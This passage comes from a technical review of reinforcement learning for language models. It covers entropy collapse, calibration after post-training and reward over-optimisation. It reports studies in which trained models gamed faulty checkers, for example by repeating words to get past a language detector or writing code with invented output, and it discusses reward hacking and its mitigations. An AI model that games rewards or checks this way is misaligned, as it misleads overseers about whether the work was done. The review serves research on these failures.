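The mistake comes from misapplying a theorem about linear optimisation. The set of all possible distributions has corners, each with all the probability on one response. A linear objective such as J always has an optimum at some corner, but it may have others elsewhere. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their detailed proof that every distribution over correct responses achieves the same value, but they then draw a conclusion only about optima at corners. That conclusion is much weaker than the proposition in their main text, which holds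 only when exactly one response is correct.

If a mathematics question has one right answer, an optimal policy always gives that answer, so its entropy over final answers is zero. Its entropy over full responses can be higher, because the answer may have many valid derivations, each with many possible wordings. A policy that chose among ten correct responses with equal probability would earn the full reward with an entropy of 2.30 nats.

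### How equally good responses disappear

Since the reward doesn't favour A over B, any narrowing between them must come from the way training moves the policy. With the ordinary policy gradient, this happens even without random sampling. The gradient multiplies each logit's change by the response's probability, so for two correct responses with the same advantage A,

change in log(pₐ/p_b) ≈ η (pₐ − p_b) A

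The more probable response keeps gaining probability relative to the other as long as A is positive. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves a similar result for a simple model that mixes several fixed policies and learns how much weight to give each. If the policies don't all earn the same reward, those that earn less than the highest reward lose all their weight, and among those tied for the highest, the ratio of a larger weight to a smaller one keeps increasing.

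*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) instead concludes that GRPO's average update leaves the ratios among correct responses roughly unchanged. The results differ because the two analyses assume different kinds of update step. In this paper's equations, each log-probability changes according to its advantage, as in a natural-gradient step, so the probabilities of two correct responses with equal advantages rise by the same factor. Neither analysis fully describes a language model, because reinforcing one response also changes the probabilities of others.

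Even if the average update is neutral, chance can remove variety. Suppose two correct responses are equally likely, but a group of eight sampled responses includes five copies of the first and one of the second. All six copies have the same advantage, so the update reinforces the first response five times and the second once. The first is then more likely to appear in the next group. If a correct response has a probability of 0.05, about 66% of groups of eight won't contain it, and the updates from those groups won't reinforce it directly while competing responses gain probability.

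*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this cycle for GRPO and related methods, treating all solutions that use the same reasoning strategy as one response. It confirms each step in small experiments where the full distribution is observable. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that such drift doesn't require an informative reward. If a faulty checker accepts wrong responses as often as right ones, GRPO favours neither kind on average, but the policy still drifts.

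In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) make a stronger claim about whole strategies, which they define as groups of responses whose probabilities rise and fall together when training reinforces any one of them. To check that these groups correspond to recognisable methods, they had another language model label correct solutions to mathematics problems by method. Solutions using the same method reinforced one another far more than solutions using different methods.

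They then proved that GRPO, DAPO and GSPO will, with high probability, concentrate nearly all of a prompt's probability on one strategy. The theorem requires a very small learning rate, responses that are long but within certain limits, and accuracy that stays strictly between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the sampling policy is updated at every step, so it doesn't cover the repeated updates that Petrenko and colleagues blame for much of GRPO's loss of entropy.

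Huang and colleagues use the result to explain why accuracy dropped abruptly late in training in their experiments with Qwen and Phi models. This part of their argument is less direct, because a policy could be accurate with one reliable method per question. The explanation relies on a second theorem, which gives the minimum number of usable strategies needed to reach a given accuracy across a varied set of questions. Models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters met that minimum, but this doesn't show that falling below it caused the drops.

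The theorem covers DAPO and GSPO, which preserved much of the policy's token entropy in Petrenko and colleagues' experiments. Both results can hold because token entropy also reflects variation in wording. A policy that solves every equation by substitution can still phrase each step in many ways, so its token entropy may stay high after it has stopped using any other method.

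## Does reinforcement learning make language models overconfident?

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model more confident in its wrong answers, but it doesn't always worsen calibration overall. On multiple-choice questions, the token probabilities of base models are much better calibrated than those of the chat models built from them, although reinforcement learning is only one of the training steps that turn one into the other. On mathematics, the reinforcement learning method GRPO raised a model's confidence, but its expected calibration error (ECE) fell because accuracy rose faster. The confidence models state in words or numbers is usually too high, but models that reason at length before answering tend to state it more accurately.

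### Before and after post-training

Post-training turns a base model into one that follows instructions. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows, using rewards from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known measurement. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a collection of four-option questions in 57 subjects. ECE was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO. OpenAI measured confidence as the token probability of each option from A to D, including the options the model didn't choose.

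ECE is smaller when it is calculated over all four options than over the chosen answer alone. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.97 and each other option 0.01, and is right 80% of the time. Its confidence in the chosen answer is 17 percentage points too high. One of the other three options is right 20% of the time, but together they get only 3% of the probability, so each is about 6 points too low. The average gap over all four options is 8.5 points (an ECE of 0.085), half the gap for the chosen answer. GPT-4's confidence in its chosen answers may therefore have been too high by more than its ECE of 0.074.

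Later open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU. It tested the post-trained versions both with a plain prompt and in the chat format, which divides the text into user and assistant turns. The table gives the ECE of token probabilities.

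| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, so worse answers didn't cause the loss of calibration. Most of the loss appeared even with the plain prompt, and the chat format added a little more.

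The researchers also showed each model the four options one at a time and asked how likely each was to be correct. When they measured confidence by the probability of the token "true", average ECE rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.29 in the chat models. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, it rose from 0.39 to 0.61. Only one option in four is right, so a model that endorses every option it is shown gets an ECE near 0.75. These large values therefore partly reflect a tendency to agree with a given answer, rather than overconfidence in an answer the model would have chosen.

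Chat models are evidently also more confident in text presented as their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the assistant's turn to the user's, average stated confidence fell by 18 percentage points.

None of these comparisons isolates reinforcement learning, because the post-trained models had also been through supervised fine-tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how much its sampled answers agreed. They found that post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, whether they answered in a word, in a sentence or after step-by-step reasoning. They came closer to isolating reinforcement learning in one case, where they could compare two stages of post-training. The model that had also learned from people's preferences was worse calibrated than the version with supervised fine-tuning alone.

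Their theory predicts this difference because rewarding good responses, unlike next-token training, doesn't penalise miscalibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a practical reason why the problem persists. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise benchmark scores have no incentive to preserve a model's uncertainty.

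### GRPO on mathematics

Ma and colleagues isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO for about 120 steps on mathematics problems, with its extended reasoning mode switched off. They tested it on AIME 2024 with eight responses per problem and calculated confidence from token probabilities. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so almost every response had nearly the same high confidence.

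This overconfidence predated GRPO. Before any further training, every model that Ma and colleagues tested on two sets of AMC competition problems had an ECE above 0.3. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training when it was released.

The next table gives Qwen3-8B's average results on five collections of mathematics problems, including AIME 2024.

| Measure | Token probability, before GRPO | Token probability, after GRPO | Stated confidence, before GRPO | Stated confidence, after GRPO |
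|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that GRPO damages calibration from a rise in the positive calibration error (PCE) of token probabilities, from 0.312 to 0.362. They describe these figures as results on AIME 2024, but their table lists them as averages over all five collections. On AIME 2024, PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505, while expected calibration error fell from 0.461 to 0.370. The two measures moved in opposite directions on all five collections.

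The PCE values call for caution because they are larger than the ECE values on all five collections after GRPO. PCE adds up only some of the gaps that ECE adds up, so it can't be larger if both use the same predictions and bins. The researchers may have averaged PCE over the overconfident bins alone. It would then measure how severe the overconfidence is where it occurs, but not how common it is.

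Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 27.5% to 42.5% during training, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank from about 60 percentage points to 55. But the wrong answers probably became harder to recognise. Average confidence after training was 0.98, so even if every right answer had a confidence of 1, the wrong answers averaged at least 0.97. Before training, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.83.

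The published ECEs for AIME 2024 are well below these gaps of 0.60 and 0.55, but ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The confidence averages and the ECEs must therefore come from different responses or different calculations, so the direction of the gaps is more reliable than their size.

AUROC, which measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, fell on four of the five collections when confidence was measured by token probabilities. For stated confidence, it ended at 0.532, little better than chance. But GRPO raised AUROC on three programming benchmarks, on one of them from 0.659 to 0.788, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make confidence less useful.

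### Does response length change the picture?

Chat models usually write longer responses than base models. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, argue that earlier studies misjudged the effect of fine-tuning by ignoring this. Each token may be more predictable while the whole response contains more uncertainty. Their measure, Canopy Entropy, adds up the entropy of every choice along a response, including the choice to stop, and averages the total over prompts and responses:

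Canopy Entropy = E[Σₜ H(next token | prompt, earlier tokens)]

They prove that this equals the entropy of the distribution over whole responses. To estimate it, they generated 100 responses to each of 100 prompts per task, using the base and post-trained versions of three models. Uncertainty per token fell in all 12 comparisons, but the total for a whole response sometimes rose.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
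|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −27% | −76% | −88% |
| Programming | −61% | −61% | −97% |
| Sentence completion | −87% | −81% | −53% |
| Story writing | +2% | −64% | +29% |

Gemma's stories show how this can happen. Their entropy per token fell from 2.08 to 0.80 nats, but the published totals imply that their average length grew from about 330 to 1,120 tokens. Cheng and colleagues also found that, after controlling for length, entropy per token was about three times as strongly related to differences in meaning in the post-trained models as in the base models. More of the post-trained models' remaining uncertainty concerned the content of their responses.

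This is a fair objection to claims about diversity that rest on entropy per token, but a weaker one to claims about overconfidence, because Canopy Entropy doesn't measure whether answers are right. On mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, the total fell as well. The study also compared base models with fully post-trained ones, so it doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of supervised fine-tuning.

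Length does affect confidence when it is measured as the product of all the token probabilities in a response. The expected negative log of this product equals the Canopy Entropy. For the post-trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics this was 40.5 nats, so a typical response had a probability below 10⁻¹⁷. Ma and colleagues define confidence as this product, but their average of 0.88 for the same model is too high to be a product over whole solutions. It is much closer to an average per token, which is about 0.85 based on Cheng and colleagues' figures.

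If Ma and colleagues did use such an average, the rise to 0.98 is partly entropy collapse measured another way. Most tokens in a solution are ordinary wording and routine algebra. GRPO could raise the average by making these tokens more predictable, without making the model much surer of its final answer.

### Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on the same data

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared three training methods by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each for 1,600 steps on the same data from seven tasks. Four tasks required choosing a label, one was school mathematics problems, and two were trivia questions with and without retrieved documents.

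The third method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from pairs of responses in which one is preferred. Its loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

m = β [log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(other)/π₀(other))]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the scale. The loss depends on the margin in the same way as two-class cross-entropy, so a larger margin always lowers it. The margin depends only on how the two probabilities have changed relative to each other, so the loss doesn't train the model to make either probability match how often a response is right.

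For the labelling tasks, confidence was the probability the model gave its chosen label, rescaled so that the probabilities of the available labels summed to 1. For the other three, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table averages all seven tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
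| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that likelihood training produces calibration, while optimising a reward inflates confidence. The first claim fits the results much better than the second, since GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE. They attribute the improvement to higher accuracy. GRPO raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, which would lower an overconfident model's ECE by 0.024 if its confidence stayed the same. ECE actually fell by 0.028.

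That explanation doesn't hold for every task. On trivia questions without documents, GRPO cut ECE from 0.255 to 0.191 and raised AUROC from 0.829 to 0.869, although accuracy hardly changed. The training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so GRPO probably rewarded the model for judging its answers well. Reinforcement learning can apparently make a model's confidence more accurate when the reward depends on that confidence.

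The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests the effect of further reinforcement learning and can't show what the first round did. Supervised fine-tuning also had an advantage, because it minimised NLL, a proper scoring rule, on the same kinds of labels and yes-or-no answers that the researchers later used to measure confidence. The results are good evidence that supervised training can restore calibration on the tasks it covers, but not that it preserves calibration in general.

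Xie and colleagues also show why extreme confidence is a practical problem. They let the model look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidences were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so an operator could use the threshold to choose how cautious the system should be.

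### Are reasoning models better calibrated?

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that these models' stated confidence was better calibrated than that of ordinary chat models, which suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always damage calibration.

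The study compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same four families, each with about 32 billion parameters. The models chose one of ten confidence ranges for each answer to trivia or exam questions. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The results for two of the reasoning models are identical in every column, which is probably a copying error, so there may be fewer than 36 separate comparisons.

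On one set of trivia questions, the chat model Qwen2.5-Instruct had an ECE of 0.129, while the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since they were right 72% and 73% of the time. The chat model placed more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence ranges, while the reasoning model used more of the scale.

The improvement seems to come from the reasoning itself. When Yoon and colleagues removed the passages of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning that explored alternatives or switched approach, its ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning. They also gave ordinary chat models three examples of such reasoning to imitate, and GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 without further training.

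The study shows that a model whose training included reinforcement learning, directly or through imitation, can state its confidence fairly accurately if it first explores how it might be wrong. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning improves calibration, because R1-Distill-Qwen learned to reason by imitating the output of another model that had been through reinforcement learning, and the chat models in the comparison had also been through post-training.

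In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. The models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. They were well calibrated on questions that required recalling knowledge, where their accuracy was also high, but poorly calibrated on graduate-level science. These results don't contradict Yoon and colleagues, because the study didn't include matching chat models, and a reasoning model can be better calibrated than its predecessor and still be overconfident.

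The two studies do conflict over the effect of longer reasoning. Yoon and colleagues interrupted responses at different points and found that stated confidence became steadily more accurate as the reasoning progressed. Mei and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to high and found that the models became more overconfident, especially when their answers were wrong. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) also found that larger reasoning budgets increased overconfidence, in this case about climate science statements, though it judged the models against experts' confidence ratings rather than right and wrong answers.

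Reasoning may stop improving calibration after a certain point. When Yoon and colleagues forced their models to keep reasoning past the point where they would have stopped, calibration didn't reliably improve. Reasoning up to that point may find real alternatives, while further reasoning mostly adds arguments for an answer the model has already chosen. No experiment here tests this explanation directly, and the studies also used different models and questions.

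Training can also fail to change a model's stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a run that used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, with rewards for both correctness and accurate stated confidence. Over 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. ECE fell when accuracy rose, ranging from 0.222 at the lowest accuracy to 0.121 at the highest. The run was only lightly tuned, so a better configuration might have worked.

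### Which kinds of confidence deteriorate?

The evidence that post-training worsens calibration is strongest for token probabilities on multiple-choice questions and for agreement among samples on short-answer questions. Both are well calibrated in base models and become less so after post-training in several model families. Reinforcement learning's contribution is less certain, because few studies measure the same model between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

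When a model is already overconfident, further reinforcement learning often improves its ECE as accuracy rises, while its confidence becomes no better, or even worse, at separating right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that ECE and the Brier score improved during training but AUROC fell, even when the reward included a term for calibration. After such training, a model's confidence may be a better guide to how often it is right overall but a worse guide to which answers to check. The main exceptions are the gains in AUROC on programming and trivia.

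The calibration of stated confidence doesn't follow this pattern closely, since it was already poor in many of the models before further training. It varies more with how a model reasons before giving a number than with whether its developers used reinforcement learning.

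## How is overconfidence linked to optimising a flawed reward?

Reinforcement learning can make a model nearly certain of a bad answer because of a modest error in the reward. Developers rarely have a reward that measures exactly what they want, so they train models on an approximation. Past some point, further training raises the measured reward but worsens performance on the true goal, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. Heavily over-optimised models often have low entropy, but there is little evidence that low entropy causes over-optimisation, and rewarding entropy doesn't reliably prevent it.

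### Measuring over-optimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Asking people to judge responses at every stage of training would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy. Because they could compute the gold score of any response, they could see when the gold score stopped rising with the proxy score.

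They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 responses moves 5.9 nats away. The gold reward R, counted from its starting value, followed these curves:

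best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Meanwhile, the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

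Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. As their size grew, b fell smoothly and the gold reward reached a higher peak. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the true reward eventually falls. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then the true reward rises by half a point on average for each point gained on the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary responses that longer ones are better, and then give its highest scores to extremely long ones.

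They also describe overfitting as a special case of this problem, in which the proxy is the score on a finite training set and the goal is the score on new data. This description fits the classifiers whose test NLL rose as their training NLL fell.

### What later work has changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also applies to methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

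Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

√min(log M, K)

The best of N normally distributed rewards is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 nats more KL.

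Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward for the smallest proxy followed √log M with an R² of 0.992. Log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The results therefore support steeply diminishing returns more strongly than they support the square root. They selected or reweighted stored responses instead of training a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested in real reinforcement learning.

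The effect of policy size is less settled. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same distance. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this result rests on only two sizes and cites conflicting evidence. Under direct methods, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion, but in other experiments more capable agents often reached higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards.

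### How an error in the reward becomes confidence

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which makes it costly to move away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the measured reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

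β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π\*. The optimum is therefore π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Comparing two answers shows what happens to an error:

log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

If the reward model overrates one answer by 1 relative to another, the gap between their logits shifts by 1/β in favour of the overrated answer. At β = 0.2, that is a shift of 5, which multiplies the odds of choosing that answer over the other by about 148.

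Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B are good and C is bad, but the reward model gives A and B a score of 0 and C a score of 1.

| Policy | Probability of C | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.11 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 1.45 |

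The reward model's error is the same in the last three rows, but with a weak penalty it makes the policy nearly certain of its answer. At β = 1, the policy is already worse than the reference, yet its entropy is slightly higher because the reward has moved probability to an answer that was unlikely before. Entropy doesn't fall below its starting value until C has a probability of about 0.49, so a developer watching only entropy would miss the early damage.

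Entropy also can't show whether the reward was right. If C were the good answer, every number in the table would be the same, but the fall in entropy would reflect successful learning.

Gao and colleagues mention that this training can be viewed as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior belief and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On that view, a calibrated reference policy stays calibrated only if r/β matches the real strength of the evidence. That match is not guaranteed, because developers usually choose β to limit drift.

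A KL penalty limits only how far the policy moves from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it acted like early stopping and did not increase the gold reward at a given distance, although they warn that this result may depend on training settings.

### Reward models that prefer confident answers

A reward model can also overrate confidence itself. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to responses from a benchmark for reward models. They then compared how reward models rated the same response with a high score (7 to 10 out of ten) and with a low one (0 to 3). The models consistently preferred the high-confidence version, even for responses that the benchmark marked as worse.

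Training against such a reward teaches a model to state high confidence regardless of its answer. In Leng and colleagues' experiments with Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, PPO generally improved accuracy but worsened the ECE and AUROC of stated confidence compared with supervised fine-tuning. This is one way chat models can become overconfident.

They tried two corrections. One fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. On school mathematics problems, it lowered Llama3-8B's ECE by 0.064 compared with ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score:

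reward = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the response with its stated confidence removed, r̄ is a running average of past scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, a response that scores 1 above average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 below average loses 0.8.

Both corrections lowered calibration error without a general loss of accuracy, but they depend on the reward model to determine which responses should have high confidence, so a fluent wrong answer can still earn a bonus for certainty. The formula is also linear in the stated confidence s, so stating 0 or 1 always maximises the expected reward. This means that the formula, like absolute error, isn't a proper scoring rule.

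### No credit for "I don't know"

Even a reward that grades every answer accurately can encourage a model to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses grading that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper graded this way.

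Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score of a guess is

p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, an error must cost 3 points.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary grading discourages a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On 4,326 factual questions, the safeguard reduced errors in all four commercial models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also reduced their accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who compared only accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard.

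The usual RLVR reward has the same form as these benchmarks, so it reinforces lucky guesses and scores an honest "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. This creates an incentive to answer, which isn't quite the same as an incentive to be overconfident. A model could guess and add that it is only 10% sure without losing any reward, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

Models also guess before they are trained on any reward. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model must produce some false statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but grading for accuracy alone discourages abstaining.

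### When an automatic checker is wrong

RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic check, but these checks also make errors. Earlier studies mostly treated the errors as random and concluded that moderate error rates only slow training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies systematic errors, which depend on the response, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid them.

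Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, whose answers are easy to check. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then built specific faults into the checker.

Rejecting correct answers mostly delayed training. In the most extreme version, the checker rejected every response written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to get past the language detector by repeating words, and both models then learned arithmetic. Random errors also delayed training but had little effect on the final result.

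Accepting wrong answers did more lasting harm. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, it was soon accepting nearly every response. That left GRPO with almost no differences in reward to learn from, so accuracy stopped improving at a lower level. Accuracy also levelled off early when the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly". When it accepted any response containing "python", the models learned to write code with invented output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

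To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues computed the average advantage that responses containing a trigger would receive from a perfect checker. This average, which they call the conditional advantage, and the trigger's initial frequency together largely accounted for the outcome.

| Trigger at the start | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common | accuracy levels off early | accuracy collapses |
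| Rare | trigger spreads and accuracy levels off early | trigger usually disappears |

A checker's overall error rate did not reliably predict training results. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

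Using the true check on one step in ten was enough to restore most of the lost progress when accuracy would otherwise have levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two. These results come from one arithmetic task with faults deliberately planted in the checker, and real checkers may have several faults that interact.

### Keeping uncertainty about the reward

Over-optimisation happens partly because the reward model is overconfident. In one proof, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected true reward, given the available comparisons. Under their assumptions, any policy's average proxy reward then equals its average true reward, so optimising harder can't make the true reward fall. The decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured requires a proxy that scores some responses higher than its evidence justifies.

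Developers can estimate that missing uncertainty by training an ensemble of several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. They then lower the score of responses on which the models disagree, either by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average or by using the lowest score. In the earlier example, suppose three reward models give C scores of 2, 1 and 0 but agree on A and B. The average is still 1, so at β = 0.2 averaging alone leaves C with a probability of 0.97. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the probability to 0.38, and using the lowest score returns it to 0.20. But if all three models give C a score of 1, there is no disagreement to penalise, and C's probability stays at 0.97.

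*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over rewards. One way to use this distribution is to assume a moderately unfavourable version of it, with a KL penalty to limit how unfavourable it is. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², a standard calculation gives an effective reward of μ − s²/(2τ), where a smaller τ means more caution. This effective reward can replace r in the formula for the KL-penalised optimum.

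Published results support ensembles, within limits. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments in which cautious ways of combining scores substantially reduced over-optimisation, particularly when the preference labels were noisy. It also describes a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement between reward models was only weakly related to their actual errors. They attributed this partly to fine-tuning every member of the ensemble from the same language model. Members that share a starting point are likely to make similar errors. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking with a method that combines ensemble disagreement with disagreement among human annotators. That figure comes from simulated control and decision tasks and may not carry over to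 language models.

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes addresses the problem more directly, because the comparisons then cover the responses the policy now produces. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold reward by b d log k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that retraining slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

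Other methods change the constraint on the policy without estimating uncertainty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the gradient and finds that this method is robust to inaccurate reward models, but that periodically resetting the reference policy works slightly better with the most accurate reward model.

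### Does low entropy cause over-optimisation?

If low entropy caused over-optimisation, rewarding entropy should reduce it. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested this by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy reward. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts. At the highest learning rate, all three over-optimised whatever the strength of the entropy reward. At a lower rate, the smallest model trained stably, but it did about as well without the entropy reward. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised even at the lowest rates they tried, although a KL penalty kept it stable at a much higher rate.

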